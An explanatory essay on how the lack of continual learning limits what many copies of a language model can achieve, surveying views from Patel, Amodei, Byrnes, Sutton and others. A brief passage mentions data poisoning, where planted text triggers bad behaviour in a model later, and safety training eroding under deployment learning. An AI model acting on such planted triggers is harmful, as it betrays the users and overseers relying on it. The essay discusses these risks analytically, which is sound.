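# How far the lack of continual learning limits what many AI copies can do together

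## What copies of a trained model share, and what they lose

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text, including computer code and commands for other software. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that store what it learned in training. A developer that has the weights can run thousands or millions of copies at once, each on its own task, if it can pay for enough machines. Every copy starts with everything the model learned in training. Working on a task normally does not change the weights, so what a copy learns there does not become a lasting skill or pass to the other copies.

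Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience in use, without the loss of earlier abilities. Today's AI systems have it only in part, and researchers disagree about how much this limits a large group of copies. The disagreement matters because the ability to run so many copies is the main reason to expect that AI copies together could outperform humanity, even if no single copy were much more able than a skilled person.

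### Three forms of superintelligence

The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks vastly better, roughly as humans think better than other animals, and could do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, none of which has to be exceptional, that together do far better than any thinking system in existence today, over a wide range of broad fields.

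Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than present human groups, as AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* points out. A large corporation is a strong example of collective intelligence, but it does not meet this definition. A million AI copies that together did the work of one good multinational company would not meet it either, though they would be worth a great deal of money.

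The forms also suit different work. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, a collective is especially good at tasks that its members can split up and do in parallel, and it improves by adding members or organising them better. Adding members helps less when a task can't be split. In the summary's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find one fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one. Bostrom nonetheless thought that each form could eventually produce the others, so a collective that could not do the work of a quality superintelligence might still build one.

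Software seems well placed to reach the collective form, for reasons given in Bostrom's list of the advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Under "duplicability", Bostrom notes that one can quickly make as many exact copies of a program as the hardware will hold, whereas a human child starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what its parents learned. Under "goal coordination", he describes a "copy clan", a group of identical or almost identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the conflicts of purpose found in any large human organisation. In the entry on memory sharing, he adds that a billion copies of a program could synchronise their databases periodically, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour.

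Duplicability already holds for language models. Bostrom described it in a 2009 essay for the website Edge as the ability of each new copy to begin with all the knowledge its predecessors had accumulated. Memory sharing is a separate claim because it concerns what the copies learn after they are made, and copying passes on only what the model knew when it was copied. Bostrom wrote that sharing memories directly requires a standard format for what a mind has learned, and he expected the first computer emulations of human brains to lack one. Text gives language models such a format for facts and instructions, since any copy can read it, but it is much less clear that text can convey skill.

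Later writers have tended to treat the two advantages together. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the site of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a company run by a central AI that repeatedly sends out specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they have learned. The essay is about AI that can do basically anything a person can, and its stated chance of being roughly right is only 25%. Sending out such copies is possible now, but it is doubtful that the central AI could reabsorb what they learn.

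### From training to use

A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and each connection has a weight that controls how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network gives useful outputs. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on sample answers, human preferences, or problems whose solutions a program can check.

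The developer then stops training the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A frozen model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Developers collect feedback, fine-tune a new version on it, then test and release that version, but they do this in separate updates, and a user's conversation doesn't change the model the user is talking to. The freeze is reflected in published knowledge cutoffs. *Claude Fable 5*, a page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists cutoffs of January 2026 for Fable 5, May 2026 for Claude Opus 5 and February 2025 for the older Haiku 4.5. A model has information about later events only if someone supplies it. As late as October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni wrote in Google Research's *The sleep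 framework* that language models remain largely static once deployed.

A copy can still adapt while it works, using the text in its context window. This is the limited amount of text it can consider at one time, including its own replies. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to "working memory", as opposed to the data the model was trained on. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has a window of one million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), or roughly a dozen novels. Within that window the model can pick up a new format, rule or correction and apply it at once, without any change to its weights. For example, a chatbot that has been corrected can get the point right for the rest of the conversation. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI first showed it on a broad scale with GPT-3 in 2020.

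In-context learning has two limits. First, accuracy and recall decline as the context window fills, which Anthropic calls "context rot" in its documentation. Long sessions therefore rely on compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary and loses some of the detail. Second, the next session starts with the same weights and an empty window.

Still, many AI products in 2026 save notes outside the model and load them back into the context window later. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from a news outlet that covers AI, describes how Claude keeps information from past chats in a separate database and consults it much as it would an attached file. Programmers also write down rules and reusable procedures, known as skills, for coding agents (models that act through software tools) to read at the start of a job. This naive file-based memory has worked surprisingly well,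 according to *How we teach AI models*, a post by a developer. Copies can therefore carry notes from one session to the next, but they lack lasting learning in the weights.

Some writers do not regard notes as learning. In *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke compares a model with notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The disagreement is partly about the word "learning" and, more substantively, about what a note can hold. A formula helps to show where the two kinds of learning differ.

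### One rule for both kinds of learning

The CLE Team, the group that built *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents improve with experience, writes the general case as a single update. A learner has weights θ and a stock of retained information outside the weights, s. It gathers experience e, and an update procedure U turns all three into the learner's next state:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

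U takes the old weights, old notes and experience, and returns new weights and new notes. For a language-model agent, the notes sit in the harness, the software that runs the model's tools and manages its context. Experience is the record of what the agent did and what came back, plus any corrections or scores. U can be a training run or just a step in which the model writes itself a reminder.

Freezing the model switches off half of the output:

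(θ, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

The weights don't change while the agent runs, so it can retain what it learns only through its notes. An ordinary chat session with no memory feature saves no notes either. Most agents run with frozen weights because continual updates are resource-intensive and complex, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper that puts all of an agent's learning into an external library of skills.

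Weights affect every word the model produces. A note has an effect only if the harness finds it and puts it into the context window, where it takes up room, and the model then applies it sensibly. But a person can read, correct or delete a note. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can remove a harmful document, while nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from the weights. When the developer replaces a model, the new one can also read the same notes, whereas a lesson in the old model's weights may be lost, as Goedecke points out.

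### Why training stops at release

Updating a model in use is not mechanically hard. Goedecke calls it the same process as fine-tuning, with new user input going through the developer's existing pipeline. The hard part is improving the model this way. The oldest obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training, which research on small networks showed in 1989. A network spreads its abilities over shared weights, so training on new material changes weights that older abilities depend on, and nothing in the new material corrects those changes.

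*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the problem formally. A learner is given tasks in order. At task k it has the data for that task, while the data for tasks 1 to k−1 are missing or available only in restricted form. The aim is to keep the total expected error over all k tasks low, but the learner can directly measure only its error on task k. If a developer trained a model on bookkeeping alone for a month, its bookkeeping errors would fall, but its errors in French or contract law could rise without anything in the training data to reveal it. Holding the weights still protects the old abilities, but the model then learns less of what is new. The field calls this the stability-plasticity trade-off.

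Human memory handles new information better than language models do. According to Transformer, the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex adjusts slowly, and language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus.

Large models still forget when they are trained further. In their survey, Hou and colleagues cite experiments on models of one to seven billion weights, small by current standards, in which domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all got worse as fine-tuning went on, and the larger models in that range lost more. Some of this may be less serious than it looks, because other work in the survey found that part of the loss was recoverable. The model still had the knowledge but had stopped applying it properly. The survey also describes a fairly simple method that let a model of ten billion weights learn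 from new text while losing almost none of what it already knew, by mixing in a small sample of the original training data and controlling the size of the weight changes. This result helps explain why developers train models in a separate phase, where they can mix old material with new, test the result and discard a run that went badly. A model that learned live from its users would have none of these protections unless someone built them in.

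Forgetting is probably not the only reason developers keep training separate from deployment. Goedecke stresses that training needs constant human supervision and still involves a good deal of luck. He also worries about poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that a model learns from and that triggers bad behaviour much later, perhaps after the model has gained access to someone's payments. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, so learning during deployment could erode it, and that safety tests describe a fixed model and go out of date once it starts to change. It is hard to say how much each reason matters to developers, but all of them favour keeping the separation, and a partial fix for forgetting would not by itself persuade a company to let its flagship model learn from its users.

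### Two deficits: accumulation and pooling

The lack of continual learning creates two problems for a group of copies. Each copy may fail to build up skill over time (a failure of accumulation), and the copies may fail to share what they have learned (a failure of pooling).

Suppose a developer places 1,000 copies of one model in 1,000 accounting firms for a month. They start with the same knowledge of double-entry bookkeeping, common software packages and the tax rules up to their knowledge cutoff. By the afternoon of the first day, they have begun to differ. One copy has found that its firm's bank feed enters some payments twice at the turn of the month, and a partner has told another copy how a particular client wants expenses grouped. Each handles the matter correctly for the rest of the session because the correction is in its context window.

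Without notes, the copy has lost both lessons by the next morning and the partner has to explain them again. With notes, the copy reads "check the bank feed for double entries on the 1st" and does so. By the fourth week its file may be long and quite useful, but a human trainee would also have developed, for example, a sense of which discrepancies deserve a phone call and which will sort themselves out. The copy has only as much of that sense as it had on the first morning, plus whatever somebody managed to write down. In accounting or any other job, the seriousness of the accumulation deficit depends on how much of what a trainee learns the copy neither had at the start nor can get from notes.

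Suppose 400 of the firms use the same invoicing program, and a recent update makes it round sales tax wrongly. Up to 400 copies will run into the fault and work out a fix separately, even if they all keep good private notes. Together, the copies have worked 1,000 months, or about 83 years. With perfect pooling, every copy would start the second month with 83 years of experience, compared with one month with private notes alone and none without notes. The 83-year figure overstates the benefit of pooling, since many of the lessons repeat one another and many, like a client's preferred expense categories, are no use at any other firm. Some firms would also refuse to share anything drawn from their books.

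Fixing one deficit can leave the other in place. If each copy updated its own weights every night (online training), each might become good at its own firm's work, but the developer would then have 1,000 different models, and combining their changed weights into one set, known as merging, is still a research problem. If the developer instead collected records from all the firms and fine-tuned the next release on them, every copy would get the lessons at once, including copies that had never seen an accounting firm. This would pool what the copies had learned, but only at the next release, and no copy's weights would have improved during the month. A shared file of notes helps with both deficits, within the limits of what notes can teach. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents with frozen weights, found that stored lessons stayed useful when transferred between models in either direction,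 so an organisation could give one agent's experience to any of its agents. But a file with 1,000 contributors soon outgrows any context window, and each copy has to find the few lines that matter to it.

People in organisations accumulate skill for decades but pass it on slowly, by teaching. Frozen copies of a model have roughly the opposite problem, because they share all of their training but very little of what comes after it.

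### Where the views part

Much depends on whether notes can replace changes to the weights. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects steady gains from notes as models get better at using long context windows and saved information, but it also reports that one model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up a saved note when it was irrelevant. Goedecke thinks notes are no substitute for real memory, but he also reports that companies have tried fine-tuning models on a customer's code, and that this does not reliably teach the models how the code works. If deliberate training on a workplace's material does not give a model an experienced employee's knowledge, it is unclear why automatic training would.

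People disagree widely on whether a model can safely update its weights in use. Patel, who regards the lack of continual learning as a major bottleneck, does not expect a solution within the next few years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there is some evidence the problem is not as difficult as it seems, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likewise cites recent research as a sign that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that one much-praised method from Google probably just made the model forget a little less.

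Even if that succeeds, a developer may not be able to combine what many copies have learned. Merging the weights of 1,000 copies that have each changed differently may not produce one better model. Notes from 1,000 places may contradict each other, or the useful lesson may be hard to find among trivial ones.

People also disagree about how much would follow if all of this worked. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks language models would have a transformational impact even if they stayed at about their present level, with no continual learning. Others think such models will not replace experienced people until they can gain experience themselves. In the accounting case, the gain from pooling depends on how much of the second month's work requires something a copy could have learned in the first month and did not already know from training.

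## The case that copies without learning stay beginners

Dwarkesh Patel has written both an enthusiastic account of what copying could do for AI and a widely read argument that, for now, it can do much less. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he asks what Google could do with a million AI software engineers, each with all the skill and tacit knowledge (know-how that people can't fully write down) of its most celebrated human engineers. The firm could copy a whole team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. It could also distil the experts by training specialised models to reproduce their behaviour.

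Copying reproduces whatever skills the original has, though. In that essay the original is already an expert, and Patel does not explain how it became one. In later essays he argues that today's models have no good way to become expert at a particular job, so a developer who runs a million copies gets a million capable beginners.

### Why people get better at a job

Patel (2025) set out this view in June of that year, largely from his own experience. He had spent over a hundred hours building small language model tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help him write essays. These are short, self-contained jobs with text as input and output, and he rated the models five out of ten at them. His main complaint was that the score did not rise. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things, thinking about what his audience liked and changing how they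 worked. Patel thinks people are useful mainly because they learn this way, and less because of raw intelligence.

He grants that models improve within a session. After he rewrites a paragraph of an essay and shows it to the model, its next suggestions can be good, but the improvement is lost when the session ends. So he still paid a person to do the transcripts. He guessed that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He disagreed with Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher who expected companies to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled.

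### The saxophone argument

Patel's main argument is an analogy. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that a student gets one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced. When he fails, the teacher improves the notes for the next student. Patel says no child would learn to play this way, yet this is how users have to teach a language model. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he extended the analogy to an endless line of students who write the notes themselves. He argued that even then, no text they could produce would let the next student play proficiently on the first try.

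One can set the argument out like this:

1. A frozen model can carry experience from one session to the next only in notes.
2. For many skills, no notes enable a reader who has never practised the skill to perform it well on the first attempt.
3. Most jobs depend on skills of this kind, and many of these are peculiar to one workplace, so the developer cannot train them in beforehand.
4. Therefore frozen copies will not become proficient at most jobs, however many earlier copies have done the work and left notes.

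The endless queue matters because it is a fair picture of a large population of copies. In the notation used earlier, θ stands for a model's weights and s for its notes. Let q(θ, s) be the quality of the work the model does when it starts a session with those notes, and let s_N be the notes after N sessions. If the weights stay frozen, then

q(θ, s_N) ≤ max_s q(θ, s)

The right-hand side is the quality the model would reach with the best notes anyone could write for it, and it does not depend on N. A million copies may find good notes sooner than ten, but only new weights can raise this limit. That is true by definition, so the dispute is about how high the limit is compared with, for example, the work of a person in their second year in the job.

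Written instructions can convey little of how to play the saxophone, because players adjust their breath and lip pressure by ear, and those adjustments are hard to put into words. The same is probably true of most manual skills and some office judgment, such as an accounting trainee's sense of which discrepancies warrant a phone call.

The analogy is weaker elsewhere because the student in the corridor has never touched a saxophone, while a language model has trained on a large share of what people have written about most occupations. For many office jobs, a better comparison might be an accomplished player who reads a page about how a particular band likes its numbers played and could do quite well that evening. An agent can also practise within a session by trying something, checking it and trying again, as Patel's own essay-writing shows.

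Patel himself has given a reason why learning within a session works so well. In his interview *Andrej Karpathy* (October 2025), he pointed out that a model stores far more per token for text in its context window than for text it was trained on. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 0.07 bits of weights per token. Text in the context window takes up about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, some 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, not understanding, but Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, agreed with the general point and likened what is in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. On this account, good notes can help a model more than a textbook helps a novice, provided the model already has the concepts to make sense of them.

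### Skills too small to train for

One reply to the third premise is that developers can teach job skills in advance. They already pay for practice environments in which a model learns to navigate a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel answers this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* with a story about a dinner where a biologist said her work had lately involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it.

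Patel doesn't doubt that a model could be trained to prepare slides the way one laboratory does, but he argues that the laboratory's next small task would need another training run. Each run has a fixed cost, which is worth paying for a skill like using a web browser, because vast numbers of copies will use it, but not for one laboratory's slides. Patel counts this sharing across copies as one of AI's key advantages, but he thinks most jobs contain a great many tasks like the slides, which differ from person to person and from day to day.

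I find no measurement behind this claim, and the argument depends on who has to build the training.

The strength of this argument depends on how much work it takes to teach a model a small skill. As long as engineers build each training run by hand, Patel must be right that most local skills will never get one. In June 2025 he considered a model that takes general feedback, sets itself practice problems with checkable answers and trains on those, but he thought this sounded very hard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcast tasks. The biologist could also skip training and put a few dozen labelled images into the context window. One could measure whether the model would then judge images as well as she does, but Patel offers no measurement.

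He also argues that developers would not spend money teaching models Excel if they expected them to learn on the job soon. This argument is weaker, since a company could expect such learning in a few years and still want revenue from Excel users now.

### How far it holds for text and code

Patel makes an exception for software engineering, which he calls "very text-based". Summaries can carry more of the relevant experience there than in music. Even so, he reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on, because the session summary had left out the reason for it. This is a real drawback of notes, but the missing knowledge could have been written down, and one more sentence in the summary would have prevented the problem.

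Patel's exception for programming may also be in the wrong place. Tidying a transcript is as text-based as programming, yet he rated the models at five out of ten for it. But programming often has an easy test of success as well. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) reports that current models can often complete very large programming jobs if the result is easy to check and the job needs little originality. Its author expected that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time on such jobs, even ones that would take a person years. For 90% reliability, the expected length fell to hours or days. A frozen model that can run the tests learns during the session what it got wrong, so it has less need of an experienced worker's judgment. It has no comparable test for whether a transcript reads the way Patel likes.

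Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the limit applies to text too, if the ideas are new enough. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines a language model whose training data contain no linear algebra. He predicts that if someone put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window, it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

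A model writes one token at a time, and for each token it runs everything in its context window through a fixed number of layers. The concepts of linear algebra build on one another, and nobody can grasp eigenvectors without first grasping matrices. Byrnes argues that a model learning the subject from textbooks in its context window would have to work through all of these concepts again for every token, within those few layers. He thinks writing notes to itself would not help, because the model would understand the notes no better than the textbooks. A human student could understand her own notes because weeks of studying the books would have changed her brain.

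One commenter disputed the part about notes, arguing that a model could write explanations that suit its own way of reading and get better at this with further training. Each new token would then start from a digested version of the idea. The commenter agreed that models at the time would fail the test, but doubted that automating AI research would require learning on that scale. Byrnes says that nobody had run the experiment, and he warns against concluding from his post that language models can't reach superintelligence. Most jobs also don't involve a new branch of mathematics. A company's bookkeeping has many odd local facts, but they concern invoices and accounts, which a model already understands.

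The nearest everyday case is coding agents working on unusual code. In October 2025 Karpathy said that they had helped little with nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines for building a small chatbot. He had written his own routine for keeping eight processors in step, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He blamed their memory of how programmers usually do it. This fits Byrnes's account, since the agents followed what was in their weights over what was in their context. But these were the agents of autumn 2025, and the Redwood finding is a reason not to treat the problem as a lasting limit.

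### Other researchers who see a missing ability

Karpathy told Patel that models lack anything like sleep. He suggested that a person builds up something like a context window during the day, and that the brain distils part of it into its weights overnight. He thought it would take about a decade to fix this and the other shortcomings that keep agents from doing the work of an employee or intern.

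Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, went further and included learning in his definition of the goal. He told Patel in November 2025 that a human is not an AGI (artificial general intelligence) if the term means something that can already do every job. He said people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and rely on continual learning to gain it. The superintelligence he has in mind resembles a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and is eager to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. After some readers took the interview to mean that larger models would bring no more progress, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

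Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make a more general argument, which they call the big world hypothesis. They explain it in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview about their new company, Oak Lab. They argue that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains other minds. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation, and it needs to fit the part of the world where the agent is. No amount of advance training can fit it to every place at once. Sutton's example is that nobody can generate training data for what the person across the table is thinking.

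This argument applies more widely than the saxophone example because it covers plain facts as well as tacit skills. It is a weaker objection to relying on notes, though, since a copy can write down plain facts. Javed accepts that some learning can happen in the context but insists that the weights must change too. He points to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and cannot walk, then relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. Like the saxophone example, however, this concerns a physical skill.

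Byrnes also questions the common view that AI uptake is slow because businesses take a long time to absorb any new technology. He points out that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants find a place in an economy at once. Patel quotes this argument with approval and adds that an AI worker should be easier to take on than a person, since it could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that had found one good copy could start another. He concludes that firms hold back because the models lack abilities. That is probably part of the explanation, but these immigrants are a select group, and they arrive able to sign contracts and take the blame for mistakes. Slow uptake also doesn't show which ability is missing. Karpathy's list included intelligence and computer use alongside continual learning.

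### A million first days

If the argument is right, adding copies increases the amount of work done but hardly raises its level. After a year, the thousand copies in the accounting example would still be beginners, apart from what they had in their notes, while a thousand human trainees would be starting their second year.

In a fuller version of the December essay, Patel adds that people differ enormously in what they contribute to knowledge work. Much of the value comes from the best workers, partly because one weak step can spoil a whole project. Copies of one model are all about equally good, so comparing them with the average worker overstates what they can contribute. By the same reasoning, their effect could be explosive once they match the best workers.

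A large group can partly work around this by having many copies attempt the same problem and keeping the best answer, provided there is a way to recognise it. This again favours work that is easy to check. Having the copies vote helps less, because copies that share weights tend to make the same mistakes.

The most ambitious way around this limit is to have the copies solve continual learning themselves. Patel describes the plan as a million automated Ilya Sutskevers working out how a machine can learn from experience. He compares this to losing money on every sale and hoping to make it up in volume. He finds it very implausible that researchers who lack a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century.

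Patel's argument is weak here because learning on the job and discovering a learning algorithm are different abilities. Much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments that return a score, which is the kind of work frozen models do best. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, expects automating this work to produce on-the-job learning years earlier than Patel expects it. Patel's scepticism is more convincing for the part of research that depends on judging which ideas are worth a year's work.

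### What copies that learn might do

Patel also wrote in June 2025 that the value of models will jump once they can learn on the job, because copies spread through the economy could combine what they learn in a way people cannot. One model would in effect be learning every job in the world at once, and might then quickly become a superintelligence for practical purposes, without further advances in algorithms. He calls this a broadly deployed intelligence explosion, to distinguish it from one in which AI systems write their own successors.

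Humanity already does every job, spread over billions of people, so a model that did each job as well as an experienced person would match humanity but not obviously exceed it. The gain would have to come from having all those skills in one mind, which could apply what it learned in one trade to another. Sutton and Javed agree with Patel about learning but reject the idea of a single mind. They hypothesize that no one system can learn everything, so there will be many minds of the same design that know different things. Sutskever was cautious when Patel put the single-mind idea to him. He thought very rapid economic growth was possible but hard to predict, because the world is large and its parts move at different speeds.

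Patel's account requires copies both to learn and to pool what they learn. In August 2026 he acknowledged that combining many separately updated sets of weights may be harder than updating one user's, but wrote, without giving an argument, that "in due time that too will be solved." If it isn't solved, the copies would remain separate specialists, which would still be very valuable.

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. His example was an AI video editor that after six months understands his channel as well as a human editor would. That December he predicted that developers would release what they called continual learning in 2026, and that it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. That range is roughly 2030 to 2035, so his forecast had barely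 moved. Others were more optimistic. Kokotajlo gave even odds for the end of 2028, and according to Transformer, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel's August 2026 essay discusses what will change once continual learning works, but gives no new date.

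## The case that notes and frequent retraining are enough

Many people accept Patel's description of frozen models but reject his conclusion. Some think a model with a long context window and good notes can do nearly everything that changing its weights would allow. Others point out that developers release a new model every few months, and that each new model can learn from the work of the old one's copies even though no copy learned anything lasting. Several hold both views.

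Dario Amodei has made the most modest version of the case. In a July 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he imagined a Nobel prize-winning biologist who can't read new textbooks or take in any new information. He said ten million such people would still make many breakthroughs. He was arguing that models would have a very large effect even if they kept this limitation, though he wasn't predicting that they would keep it.

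A laureate, like a model, has finished long training before the freeze, so the comparison suits research fields with a large published literature. But ten million biologists who could absorb nothing new could not learn from one another's results, and many would make the same discovery. Frozen copies can build on one another's work only if notes carry results from one copy to the next.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI goes further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, arguing that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on. He expects someone to solve it eventually, but thinks the result will be a new type of AI. Meanwhile, according to Transformer, he expects larger versions of current systems to produce something people can't tell apart from human learning.

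### What good notes would contain

*Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how notes could pass what one copy learns to later copies. On one job, a copy can take in about a dozen novels' worth of text. Before it finishes, it writes a few short memories, such as the language the firm prefers or the folder that holds the manuals, and the harness loads these into every later session. It also saves detailed documentation of what it did and found to disk, where later copies can look it up. When the developer releases a better model, that model gets the memories and documentation and starts by tidying them.

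Agents already write such notes, but not very well, and the essay gives a plausible reason. To write good notes, a model must work out which of its knowledge came from the job rather than from training, then guess how a copy that never did the job will read them. Developers could train models to do this better. After a task, the model would write its notes, and fresh copies with those notes would attempt the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The reward would be their combined score, minus a small penalty for the length of the notes. The unrelated tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. This is a proposal, and the essay reports no experiment.

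Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that one copy can leave the next a program as well as notes. Later copies can run the program without learning what its author learned. Mowshowitz is confident that with enough work he could write software that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. On this view, Patel's endless line of students could succeed by building a machine to play the saxophone. To stop Claude Code undoing Patel's optimisation, Mowshowitz would give the reason for it in a code comment, as programmers do. He also suggests starting every session with a file of examples of Patel's rewriting.

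The file of examples takes little effort and would probably help. The saxophone robot is a weaker answer, because its programmer would need to be able to tell whether it played well, which is the skill in question. Mowshowitz grants that such fixes take far more work than Patel put in and wouldn't have been a good use of Patel's time. But he points out that firms spend heavily on training people, and that in many jobs a new employee for years costs more than they bring in. He thinks few firms invest like this in an AI system because models improve so fast. If progress stalled, the investment would become worthwhile, and firms could copy the results.

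Amodei's example is programming. He told Patel in February 2026 that Claude Code's lack of experience at a user's company is not one of the main complaints about it. A new programmer may need six months to understand a large program, while the model reads it into its context window. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory, and that he didn't know how many other jobs have one.

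Much depends on how much of a job's knowledge is in a form that a copy can read. Patel asked Amodei about his video editors, who learn his taste over many months. Amodei thought an AI that had mastered using a computer could look at the history of edits, watch old interviews, read what viewers wrote about them and ask the staff questions. He gave about even odds that this would be possible within one to three years. He also thought training plus in-context learning might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't sure. In another interview that month, he doubted that continual learning was necessary, and suggested that leaving it out might be one way to keep AI systems safe. Amodei's company sells frozen models but is also working on continual learning, and he told Patel there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

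### Three years of work in one context window

Notes lose detail, so it is natural to ask whether a copy could keep everything in its context window instead. In 2025 an online commenter worked out how much room that would take. A person might read or think the equivalent of 40,000 tokens a day, which gives:

40,000 × 30 = 1.2 million tokens in a month

40,000 × 365 × 3 ≈ 44 million tokens in three years

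A month of experience would slightly exceed the one-million-token window of Claude Fable 5.1, and three years would take 44 such windows. But in July 2025, Amodei saw no machine-learning reason why a window could not hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He described the obstacles as engineering and serving the model to users.

That obstacle is substantial for a large population of copies. For every token in the window, the hardware must keep some of the model's intermediate results in fast memory. Patel put this at 320 kilobytes per token for one version of Llama 3. At that rate, a month of experience takes about 380 gigabytes and three years take 14 terabytes, which is all the fast memory in a rack of 72 Nvidia chips of the generation that arrived in 2025. A next-generation rack has 20 terabytes, and one commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* puts the price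 at about $3.40 per chip per hour. At that price, the memory alone would cost roughly $5 an hour for the month and $170 an hour for the three years.

These are rough illustrations, and the real costs should be lower. Newer models store several times less per token, and Nvidia has planned racks with about 147 terabytes of memory for 2028. But while thousands of sessions can share one set of weights, each copy with a different history would need its own stored results of that history. A million copies with three years of experience each would therefore cost far more to run than a million fresh ones.

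Patel also raised context rot and pointed out that context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then stayed in roughly the same range. Amodei answered that performance can decline this way when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then offers users longer ones. That may be right, but windows have not grown rapidly since. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold 2 million tokens, more than Claude Fable 5.1 can.

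Notes take much less room than a full record. In the essay's worked example, each task needs half of a million-token window, and the copy does ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories. The other half would fill in 50 days, by which time a new model might be available to compress the memories. If the copy added only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. The essay admits that these numbers are invented, and they hold only if the copy chooses well what to leave out.

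Neither method does much to pool what the copies learn. The commenter who made the 44-million-token calculation conceded that the approach gives up one of AI's key advantages, since it offers no straightforward way to combine what many copies have learned in one mind. If each of the 1,000 copies in the accounting example kept everything it read, together they would collect 1.2 billion tokens in a month, and no copy could hold even a thousandth of that. Notes are short enough to share, but somebody still has to decide which ones belong in every copy's context window.

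### Looking things up and being good at them

One commenter on the essay argued that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context window but can't learn to play like the best humans from a similar amount of data. On this view, consulting notes is much like searching the web, and the model still lacks the ability to form a deep new skill. The essay's author replied that he could teach Claude the rules of a game he had just made up, that it would be able to play to some extent, and that good notes on its mistakes would make the next copy play better.

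Both could be right, because a player can improve steadily without ever getting near expert level. The critic's main worry, more than chess, was whether a model could become fluent in a theory that a project is still developing. That worry resembles Steven Byrnes's prediction about a model that has seen linear algebra only in its context window. Such fluency matters a great deal for frontier research and much less for bookkeeping.

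The essay itself separates having the right information from being more intelligent. Notes supply the information, but according to the essay, real gains in intelligence come only with the next model. So the case for notes depends partly on the case for frequent retraining.

### How the next model could learn from the last

In an online exchange with Byrnes, a commenter argued that humanity's progress over millennia has little to do with how long any one person keeps learning. Each generation learns what it can and gives the next a better start. Similarly, a developer could have a million copies of a model each gather a week of experience, about 19,000 years in total, and train a successor on that experience a month later.

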